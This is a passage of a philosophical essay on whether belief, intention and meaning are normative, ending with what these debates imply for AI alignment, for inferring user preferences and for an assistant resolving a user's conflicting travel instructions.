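By contrast, something can be an umbrella without any norms on its use. You ought not to open an umbrella in a crowded lift, but it would still be an umbrella if nobody minded. There would also still be facts about how many eggs are in the fridge if nobody could think about them. Green's account therefore doesn't make every fact normative, as Gibbard worried the norm on belief would.

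It also suggests a reply to Speaks's comparison with theft. Bread would still be bread without a rule against taking other people's, but nothing would be anyone's property if everyone else were free to take it, so theft and property depend on the same rules. Green has to show that contents depend on norms in the way property does.

Green's argument that norms on belief carry over to content has a gap. A pawn exists only where the rules of chess are in force, but Green's description of content requires only that somebody *could* judge it to be true. A creature that only daydreamed would have thoughts that others could judge, but would never judge anything itself. Green excludes such creatures by assuming that anyone who has a concept must be able to make some judgement with it. Content normativists will probably accept this assumption, but someone who thinks that a creature could merely entertain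 thoughts has no reason to.

Even if we grant the assumption, the rules that follow are rules for judging. While the woman on the bus imagines that she has missed her stop, she is subject to the rule against believing it falsely, just as a chess player is subject to the rule about castling while she waits for her opponent to move. But her daydream can't break that rule. So Green's argument would establish that thinkers are always subject to norms, but not Brandom's stronger claim that each of their states is open to assessment. Even the weaker claim follows only if belief has a constitutive norm. Green takes this for granted because the Source Objection does too, but Papineau would deny it.

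## Whether a norm-laden state is still a fact about a person

Laurier observes in *What does intentional normativism require?* that naturalists have mostly rejected normativism and their opponents have mostly accepted it. Both sides tend to assume that a state can't be subject to norms by its nature and also be an ordinary fact about a person. Whether they are right depends on how norms are involved in the state.

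Suppose Anna says that she intends to go to Lisbon. She has a guidebook and has looked at flights, but she hasn't booked one. Tom says she intends to go, and Ruth says she only likes the idea. Tom's claim can be read in four ways, and on the first three he is stating a fact about Anna. First, it might be a fact from which an "ought" follows. If Ben owes Carla ten pounds, it follows that he ought to pay her, but his owing the money is still a fact about him. Second, it might be a fact that holds partly because an "ought" does, as a striker is offside only because the rules of football are in force. Third, it might be a natural fact that Tom states with the help of a normative concept. A guest's rude gesture is only a movement of his hand, but nobody can tell which movements are rude without some idea of how guests ought to behave. Fourth, Tom might be expressing a plan for what to accept in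 Anna's place, rather than describing her.

One way to compare the readings is to ask whether Tom and Ruth could still disagree about Anna's intention if they agreed on all of her behaviour and also knew everything about her brain, her past and what she would do in other circumstances. Agreement on her behaviour alone is too weak a test, because people who agree on behaviour can still disagree about plain facts. Two detectives may agree on everything a suspect did and disagree about whether he knew the gun was loaded.

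### Dirty dishes

"Socrates ought to wash the dishes" can't be true unless somebody ought to do something, so Laurier says it has normative force. "If Socrates ought to wash the dishes, he will be late" has no normative force, since it may be true even if he has no duty to wash anything. But nobody could understand it without the concept of "ought", so in Laurier's terms it still has normative content.

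Critics of normativism usually argue that statements about what people believe or want have no normative force. Laurier replies, in a way much like Hlobil's comparison with twenty dollars, that the concept of belief might involve the concept of "ought" even though no "ought" follows from the bare fact that Anna believes something.

Laurier points out that the whole debate relies on the principle that no "ought" follows from purely non-normative facts. So if "Anna believes that the flight is full" implied an "ought" without further premises, establishing that she believed it would mean establishing something normative, which observation alone could not do. Tom and Ruth could then agree on all the natural facts about Anna and disagree about her belief because they disagreed about norms.

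People don't seem to argue about beliefs this way. It sounds contradictory to say that Ben owes Carla ten pounds but has no obligation of any kind to pay. It doesn't sound contradictory to say, as Papineau does, that a man has a false belief about the grass on his lawn and does nothing wrong. That isn't conclusive, since people can miss what follows from their words, but it suggests that any "ought" comes from a further premise, such as Papineau's that the truth is sometimes worth having. If so, observation can establish a belief as well as it establishes anything else in psychology, and someone who rejects the premise can still agree about what Anna believes.

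Hill (2013), in *Meaning and Normativity*, a review of Gibbard's book, finds a hidden premise of this kind in one of Gibbard's own arguments. If a French sentence means that snow is white, it seems to follow that Pierre, who speaks French and has undefeated evidence that snow is white, ought to accept the sentence. Like Boghossian, Hill suspects that the "ought" comes from a norm of evidence, which people add without stating it. The conclusion seems less compelling if the sentence is about something nobody cares about, or if accepting it would make Pierre doubt that his beloved daughter is innocent of a crime. Pierre's feelings about his daughter should make no difference if the "ought" came from the meaning alone.

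Laurier also uses Boghossian's umbrella example, in which the "should" comes from a wish, against him. Suppose the dishes are dirty, Socrates wants them clean, and it really follows that he ought to wash them. The "ought" has to come from somewhere. Since it doesn't come from the dirt, it must come from Socrates' wanting clean dishes, which would make wanting normative.

Laurier doubts that the inference is strictly valid, and Boghossian could say that it relies on an unstated rule about taking the means to one's ends. Also, if the premises are that Socrates *believes* the dishes are dirty and wants them clean, the conclusion might show that believing is normative or that wanting is, but Laurier sees no way for it to show both.

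### Offside

Whether a striker is offside is a matter of fact, even though it depends on rules. A linesman who knows the rules can tell by looking at the players. Two spectators may agree on where everybody was standing but disagree about whether the striker was offside, because one of them is thinking of the old rule. They can settle this by looking the rule up.

If the norms that make Anna's state an intention to go to Lisbon are social, as Brandom thinks, Tom and Ruth are in a similar position. They can settle their disagreement by observation, but they have to observe the people around Anna as well as Anna. If the norms are norms of rationality that no community laid down, as Wedgwood thinks, Tom and Ruth could agree on everything that anyone does and still disagree about which dispositions are rational, and so about what Anna has in mind.

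Defenders of the social account have to explain how other people's judgements about Anna could get her to the airport. *Thoughts and oughts* defends the account against this worry and against the charge that it is circular because it seems to make my having thoughts depend on other people having thoughts about them. A defender can answer the causal worry by pointing to Anna's upbringing. Her parents and teachers held her to what she said she would do and corrected her when she forgot. This is partly why she now usually does what she says she intends to do, so the norms helped to give her states the effects they have.

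This explains how her intentions came to have their effects, but not how the content itself has any. Suppose the community changed its standards last night, so that Anna's state no longer counts as an intention to go to Lisbon, and nobody has told her. She will still go to the airport this morning. A coin may likewise still work in a drinks machine the day after the government withdraws it, because the machine responds to the coin's size and weight, not its value. The defender can say that value is still a useful guide to what the machine will accept, since coins of the same value normally have the same size and weight. People can similarly use Anna's intention to predict what she will do, though many would want more from an explanation of why she went to Lisbon.

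The charge of circularity is harder to answer. Perhaps people rewarded and punished one another before anyone had thoughts, and norms grew out of this. But apes also punish one another, so the defender would have to explain why their punishments don't already amount to norms, or accept that they do.

Wedgwood can give norms a more direct role. He thinks normative facts aren't natural facts but can still be causes, and on his view Anna reaches a conclusion partly because it is rational to reach it. A naturalist might accept the rest of his theory and try to describe the rational dispositions without using the word "rational". For "if", they might be the dispositions that never lead from true beliefs to false ones. This works fairly well for logic but is harder for the concept red, because which experiences make it rational to apply a concept depends on whether it is the concept red or, say,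 reddish-brown. So the naturalist, like Wedgwood, has to find the concept and the dispositions together.

Tanney, in her reply to Papineau, argues that nobody can account for normative phenomena in non-normative terms. Thoughts could be normative even if she is wrong, just as a kettle can be hot even though physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. Anna's intention could then both depend on norms and be a natural fact.

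### Jenny's "green"

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, normativists may be making a claim about how things are, a claim about concepts, or both. The rude gesture shows how the claim about concepts can be true without the other. The concept of rudeness is normative, but the gesture is a hand movement, and that movement starts the fight. So if only the *concept* of intending is normative, explaining how Anna's intention gets her to the airport poses no special difficulty.

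*Concepts of Concepts as Normative* (Gibbard 2009) applies the same distinction to meaning. Even if the concept of goodness isn't a natural-science concept, one can ask which natural qualities make things good. Similarly, one can ask which natural features of a word and its use make it mean what it does. Observation alone can't settle which features count, but once people agree on them, it can settle whether a word has them.

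Jerry and Tyler illustrate the difference. They disagreed about whether meaning depends on a speaker's own dispositions or on her community's. Baker describes a speaker, Jenny, who applies "green" to green things. Her neighbours do the same until a certain date, then start applying it to blue things. Jerry says Jenny means green. Tyler says she means "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's term for whatever is green and observed before that date, or blue and not observed before it.

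Suppose that a word means whatever would make the speaker's use of it most rational, given everything else about her. Jerry can then say that if Jenny meant grue, she would be repeatedly misusing her own word in good light. Tyler can say that Jenny lets her neighbours correct her, which would be very odd if theirs were a different word. They agree on everything Jenny does and would do, but disagree about which failing would be worse. Baker doesn't defend this theory, but thinks it shows how a dispute about meaning could be normative and still be about something that explains what Jenny says.

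He also thinks the dispute has limits. He imagines a theorist on an island of cannibals who knows all the same facts but declares that by "green" Jenny means red, and whose theory implies that nobody ever uses their own concepts correctly. We would suspect that this theorist was using "means" in some sense of his own, not proposing a bold theory of meaning, because a theory of meaning has to explain a good part of what people actually say. By contrast, a moral theory on which nobody has ever done what they ought to may be depressing, but it makes sense. If this is right, Jerry and Tyler must be describing something about Jenny, even if they need norms to describe it.

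### Becoming Pierre

Expressivists about norms think that people who say "you ought to leave" are expressing a state of mind, not describing a special kind of fact or reporting that they are in that state. Similarly, someone who says "ouch" expresses pain without reporting that he is in pain. According to Gibbard, the state that an ought claim expresses is like a plan. Take the claim that we ought to believe in natural selection, given our evidence, but that Hume ought not to have believed in it, given his. To accept this is roughly to plan to believe in natural selection if one has our evidence, and not to plan this for the case of having Hume's. Nobody expects to become Hume, but people often think about what to do in somebody else's position.

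Gibbard extends this to meaning. Pierre, who speaks only French, sees a dog in front of him. To work out what he means by "chien", I make two plans:

1. I imagine that I am about to become Pierre, with all his habits and evidence, but am still thinking in English. I plan to accept "That's a dog" about the situation I will be in.
2. I imagine that I already am Pierre. I plan to accept "Voici un chien".

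If my plans match in every sort of case, with "dog" in one plan wherever "chien" is in the other, I believe that "chien" means dog. On this account, a claim about what Pierre means expresses plans for which sentences to accept if one is Pierre, given his dispositions to use his words.

In a passage Boghossian quotes, Gibbard says the theory has a surprising advantage. Physics seems to describe the whole world, but its description contains no thoughts. Biologists may add how natural selection produced creatures that act as if they had thoughts, but there still seems to be a gap between saying this and saying that they really have them. If saying what someone thinks is saying something normative, the gap need not mean that the description of the world leaves something out. Most philosophers, following Kripke, had taken norms to be an extra difficulty for naturalists.

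Boghossian thinks that Gibbard's claim makes sense only if statements about what people think consist entirely of "oughts", leaving no facts about thoughts for the naturalist to explain. He rejects this because people explain behaviour by thoughts. In one of Hill's examples, a friend says, "I'll meet you at Irv's at 3. Bring your chess board", and Hill brings a chess board to the restaurant because he knows what those sentences mean. A plan for what one would accept in Hill's place doesn't explain why he brought it.

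This is a strong objection to the view that statements about thoughts consist only of "oughts", but Gibbard's theory is more moderate. In his book he says that meaning is definable in normative *and* naturalistic terms. In the 2009 talk he says that to believe that dogs bark is to accept a sentence that means that dogs bark. Whether Pierre accepts a sentence seems to be an ordinary psychological fact, and only the claim about what it means expresses a plan. So Pierre's accepting the sentence can make him cross the road, and so can the natural features that give the sentence its meaning.

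Hill replies that meanings then have effects only through those natural features, never as meanings. The social account had the same problem with the withdrawn coin. We readily accept that a medicine cures the patient through its ingredients and not through being good. It is harder to accept the same about thoughts, because the fact that Hill's friend meant three o'clock seems to be what explains when Hill turned up.

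Baker's cannibal is also a problem for Gibbard. Plans and desires can differ to any degree from what people actually do. Baker, for example, says he could fervently want everybody to start speaking in Dr. Seuss's invented words. So if a claim about meaning expresses a plan, the cannibal's claim that Jenny means red should be intelligible, however eccentric. Gibbard could insist that it is intelligible and merely expresses a terrible plan. But he supports his theory by appealing to which disagreements strike us as genuine, and the disagreement with the cannibal doesn't.

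On Gibbard's theory, people who agree on all the natural facts can still disagree about what someone means. His main example is a French physicist of 1880 who uses the word "masse". In Newton's physics, a body's mass stays constant as it speeds up, and its momentum is its mass times its velocity. In Einstein's theory, no single quantity fits both statements. One stays constant, and another, which grows as the body speeds up, gives the momentum when multiplied by the velocity. The physicist never had to choose between them, and might have been confused if asked to. Gibbard holds that what the physicist meant depends on which sentences he ought to accept if he learns of Einstein's evidence, and calls this a "quasi-fact".

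Hill points out that the ordinary idea of what a word refers to may be too vague to settle the question. This explanation also fits Tom and Ruth. If they knew everything Anna had done and would do, and still disagreed, it might be vague whether she intended to go, as it can be vague whether a man is bald. We don't need plans or norms to explain disagreement about a vague matter.

Gibbard's theory is also about creatures that accept sentences. Hill mentions the beliefs that researchers attribute to apes and infants, which can't consist in accepting sentences. Gibbard grants that there is representation without language, and that we should explain it by what it evolved to do, but he doubts that such an explanation could be precise enough for the meanings of words. On this view, saying that a chimpanzee believes there is fruit in the tree states a natural fact, whereas saying the same of Pierre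 partly expresses a plan. It seems more likely that "believes" means the same thing in both cases, and that language lets Pierre have more precise beliefs.

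## What follows for AI systems meant to do what a user intends or prefers

Little depends on whether Tom and Ruth ever settle their disagreement about whether Anna intends to go to Lisbon, but a program that books her flights has to act on one answer or the other.

### Apples and oranges

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Paul Christiano called a system A aligned with a person H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Researchers now call this property intent alignment. Suppose an assistant buys H apples because it thinks she likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, because it was trying to get H what she wanted and was only wrong about what that was. An aligned assistant would also try to do what H wants when deciding whether to ask her a question, so it would consider how much the choice matters to her, how sure it is of its guess and how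 annoying it would be to ask.

This definition relies on two attitudes, H's wanting and A's trying, and Christiano admitted that neither was clear. "Trying" can't just mean pursuing whatever the training process selected for. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but people aren't trying to have as many as possible. He found "what H wants" even more problematic, and thought that clarifying it was part of the task.

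One difficulty is that a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and values can differ. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things a system might follow. Suppose Frank, who is trying to quit smoking, tells his assistant to reorder everything he bought last month, which included cigarettes.

1. If the assistant follows his *instructions*, it orders the cigarettes.
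2. If it follows his *intentions*, it probably leaves them out, since he was thinking of groceries.
3. If it follows the *preferences his behaviour reveals*, it orders them, because he buys them whenever he passes a shop.
4. If it follows the *preferences he would have if he were rational and informed*, it probably doesn't.
5. If it follows his *interests*, it certainly doesn't.
6. If it follows *values*, it does what it morally ought to do, as Frank or his society sees it. That may depend on whether smoking is his own business.

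Gabriel finds problems with aligning AI to instructions, intentions, choices, informed preferences or interests. Following instructions literally can give people what they asked for but did not want, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can be harmful or misinformed, and a fast system will meet situations its user has no intentions about. People's choices may reflect addiction, malice, or hopes they have lowered to fit a hard life. On Hume's view, a rational and informed person could want anything, even to spend their life counting blades of grass. And stealing may be in someone's interest. Gabriel therefore prefers aligning AI to values, partly because moral principles can combine respect for a person's directions with limits on what the system may do.

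Gabriel's argument doesn't depend on what an intention is. His "ought" applies to the system and the people who build it, so Papineau could accept the whole argument.

Gabriel's categories have since become fairly standard. The survey *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) lists instruction, intention, preference and value alignment as four levels. But researchers don't always distinguish them. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites a review by Smart and colleagues of 94 papers on value alignment, of which 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them.

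The confusion affects training too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's outputs, and developers train the system to produce the kind those people prefer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) objects that this method treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that an assistant that maximally satisfies the wants people express will reinforce impulses they would later reject, as Frank might.

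### The train and the coach

Some developers try to learn what people want by watching what they choose. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, needs an assumption about how wants lead to choices. The most common one is:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × value)

Under this rule, the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of β times its value, where β measures how reliably the person picks what she values more. Suppose Priya can go to work by train, which is worth 2 to her, or by coach, which is worth 1. If β is 1, she takes the train with probability exp(2)/(exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 73% of the time. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if β is 3, she takes the train about 95% of the time.

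An assistant that sees only her choices has to work backwards, and several sets of numbers fit equally well:

| Value of train | Value of coach | β | Chance of taking the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 73% |
| −2 | −1 | −1 | 73% |

The second row is harmless, because Priya still prefers the train by the same amount. In the third, she prefers the coach and tends to choose what she likes less. The two minus signs cancel, so the third row predicts the same choices as the first. An assistant that accepted the third row would book her on coaches, and Christiano would have to call it aligned, because it would be trying to give her what she wants.

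One might hope that richer data or a preference for simple explanations would exclude the third row. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that neither will. They divide a person into a reward function, which says how much she values each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. They then suppose that the assistant already knows what she would do in every situation, so further observation can't teach it anything. The argument has three main steps:

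1. Any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, the planner could ignore the values and simply produce the behaviour.
2. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be. One is that the person values nothing and just does what she does. Another is that, in every situation, she values exactly the action she takes and nothing else. A program that already contains her behaviour needs only a few more lines to state either.
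3. For any sensible explanation, there is another of about the same length that reverses both the values and the planner, as in the third row of the table.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and more so for chocolate than for wine. They note that the length of an explanation depends on the programming language it is written in, so their argument applies only to languages that are reasonable in a sense they define.

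Asking Priya what she prefers doesn't remove the problem in principle. Her answer is also behaviour, and a reversed planner would make her say the opposite of what she thinks. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an assistant needs assumptions it can't get from observation, which they call "normative assumptions". They say that people must share some of these, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

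### Norms or hypotheses about psychology

Armstrong and Mindermann misleadingly compare their result with Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". The comparison puts a person's values on the "ought" side, but Priya's preference for the train is a fact about her, and it doesn't follow that she or anyone else ought to do anything. Scientists often need further assumptions to choose between theories that fit the same observations, but that doesn't make the assumptions norms.

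The assumption that excludes the third row can also be a claim about what wanting is. On Papineau's account of what desires are for, a state that regularly gets Priya onto trains is unlikely to be a desire to avoid them. Davidson's principle of charity would also exclude it, since that desire would make nearly everything she does unreasonable. Papineau and Davidson disagree about whether this involves a norm, as they do about Nora on her ship.

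The assistant might also have more evidence than behaviour. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who has only behaviour, with the philosopher David Lewis's, who starts from all the physical facts about a person. Lewis's interpreter could look at what happens in Priya's brain when her train is cancelled. He would still need a view about which brain states count as wants, but psychologists and neuroscientists have evidence about that.

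The word "normative" fits better when the question is which choices are mistakes. Frank buys cigarettes most days and throws them away most mornings. Perhaps he wants to smoke and has fits of remorse, or perhaps he wants to stop and gives in. Psychologists can find out how strong his craving is, how long his resolutions last and what triggers each. They may also find that he has both wants, and then asking which he really wants may be a way of asking which the assistant should serve. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Whoever decides which of Frank's choices are errors may have to take sides in disagreements like that.

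Later work has mostly treated the assumptions as hypotheses about how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much each common model of choice leaves undetermined about a person's values, and how far she can depart from the model before it yields wrong conclusions about them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends this analysis to people who, like Frank, give extra weight to immediate outcomes, a tendency psychologists can test for.

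What we can infer about a person's preferences from her behaviour depends heavily on how we model her choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning what is best for her. If we assume only that she learns well enough for her regrets to become negligible in the long run, her behaviour shows which option she likes best in each situation but not how she ranks the others. If we assume that her choices follow the exponential formula, we can estimate the rest. But that assumption requires her to know the value of every option exactly, and people don't. The formula also gives each option a number, so it can explain cyclic choices like those of Tversky's students only as chance.

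In practice, a known goal often supplies the missing assumption. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods in economics and machine learning, confirm that choices alone don't determine a person's values and beliefs. They describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assume that the server wants to win and infer his beliefs about his chances from his serves. They also report that a model of travellers' route preferences, based on 110 million Google Maps trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. This didn't require solving Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the researchers could safely assume that drivers don't want to get stuck in traffic.

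### What a good assistant does

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, propose a general assumption of this kind, which they call resource rationality: people make sensible use of limited time and brainpower. Their mistakes should therefore come mostly where thinking takes a lot of time or effort, and the choices they make after long thought should count for more. If Priya picks the train more often the longer she considers, that is evidence that she likes it. On the reversed explanation, thinking would make her choices worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say the assumption has "*normative* appeal" because using it is an attempt to make sense of people as rational creatures, which is close to Davidson's reason for charity. But psychologists can also test its predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann had doubted that anyone could work out such an approach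 in practice, and objected that one version treats people's goals as roughly those of evolution.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly argue that preferences are the wrong thing for a general assistant to follow, even if it could infer them perfectly. People's preferences vary with context and change over time, sometimes because of the assistant itself. People also have no preference between some options. Someone choosing between a poor life in a democracy and a comfortable one without political freedom may neither prefer one nor find them equally good. And preferences aren't basic, because people form them from their reasons and values. A system can't infer what I would think of C just from the fact that I prefer A to B.

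They conclude that an assistant should answer to the norms of its role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone values. It helps her make hard choices for herself, respects the values behind her requests without manipulating them, and may refuse to harm others. They think developers already train systems this way without saying so. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge how helpful or harmless the answers are, or how well they follow instructions, rather than which answers the raters would like to receive themselves.

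The norms of an assistant's role can't always be reduced to giving people what they want, because when preferences are missing or changing, there is nothing definite to give. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do accept that an assistant has to learn each user's preferences, and that in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, people can usually weigh time against comfort well enough for a ranking to work.

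A defender of preferences could also say that people have preferences about how others should help them. Frank may prefer an assistant that asks before ordering cigarettes. The two views are then hard to tell apart in Frank's case, but they still differ when a user wants help harming someone, since that user presumably prefers an assistant that doesn't refuse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) gives some support to the idea that people care about more than getting the answer they favour. It distinguishes an AI adviser that reaches the decision a person's values favour from one that reasons from those values, and reports that the reasoning matters particularly when people seek advice.

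A more serious objection is that somebody has to decide what a good assistant is. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the norms, but at present companies write them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its AI system, Claude, and the company uses the document in training. A commenter in an online discussion, *Claude's new constitution*, objects that this is far too optimistic about teaching a system values. If a system is only supposed to follow instructions, its developers can treat a refusal to cooperate as a clear sign that something has gone wrong, but they can't do so if it has complicated goals.

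OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, gives more weight to instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, says that if the company trained its models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which describes an earlier version, says that the company's instructions come first, then those of developers who build on the model, then the user's. It also says that the model should work to understand the user's goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, says that when instructions are at the same level, explicit ones take priority over implicit ones, and later ones over earlier ones.

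These norms all apply to the assistant. Boghossian, Gibbard and Papineau could each accept or reject them without changing their views on belief and desire.

### Nine o'clock in Edinburgh

Priya lives in London. She tells her assistant that she must be at a meeting in Edinburgh at nine on Friday morning, and later tells it not to have her travelling before noon that day. Perhaps she meant noon on Thursday. Perhaps she will already be in Edinburgh and is talking about the journey home. She may think the meeting is at nine in the evening, or she may not have considered the two requests together.

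Suppose first that attitude normativism is true, and that it covers intentions as well as beliefs. Then Priya may really intend both the meeting and the ban, and if she sees that she can't carry out both, she is breaking a norm that is part of what intending is. The norm requires her to give up one of them, but doesn't specify which. It applies to her and not to the assistant, so it doesn't entitle the assistant to drop one for her.

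If content normativism is true, norms partly determine what the user has in mind. Davidson's observer would lean towards the journey home or the slip about Thursday, because either reading makes her requests make sense together. But Davidson requires people to be reasonable only for the most part, and one muddled request from a sensible person is no reason to reinterpret her. An assistant that treated the charitable reading as settled might book her on a Thursday evening train, which her words rule out.

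Anti-normativists would treat the same readings as guesses about a fact. Information that Priya has a dentist's appointment on Thursday morning would make the slip more likely. On this view, means-end coherence is useful evidence because most people who call a meeting essential plan to get there, but using it as evidence doesn't require assuming that she ought to be coherent.

All three positions leave the assistant with more than one possibility, and it can easily find out more. By Christiano's test it should ask, since the meeting matters, the guess is uncertain and the question takes a few seconds. "You'd miss the meeting if you left after noon on Friday. Did you mean Thursday?" is also the kind of clarification OpenAI describes. Under the rule that later instructions take priority, the assistant would follow the ban but would still have to tell her that she'd miss the meeting. If it can't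 reach her before the last train on Thursday, booking a refundable seat is a sensible precaution, provided she lets it spend money without asking. Booking a seat isn't travelling, so it breaks neither request, and she can cancel it when she reads her messages.

The theories do differ if Priya answers, "I know. I want both." An attitude normativist can say that she has two intentions and is breaking a norm. Davidson would doubt that she intends both, if she means what she says. An anti-normativist might wait to see what she does, such as whether she packs, before deciding what she intends. But no train will give her both on any of these views, and the assistant should tell her so.

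The theory of content does affect how developers could check their assumptions about what users mean. If Papineau is right, they can test these assumptions like any other psychological hypotheses, by seeing which ones best predict what people go on to do. If Gibbard is right, two teams could disagree, as Jerry and Tyler do, about what Priya meant by "noon on Friday", and no amount of data about her would settle it.
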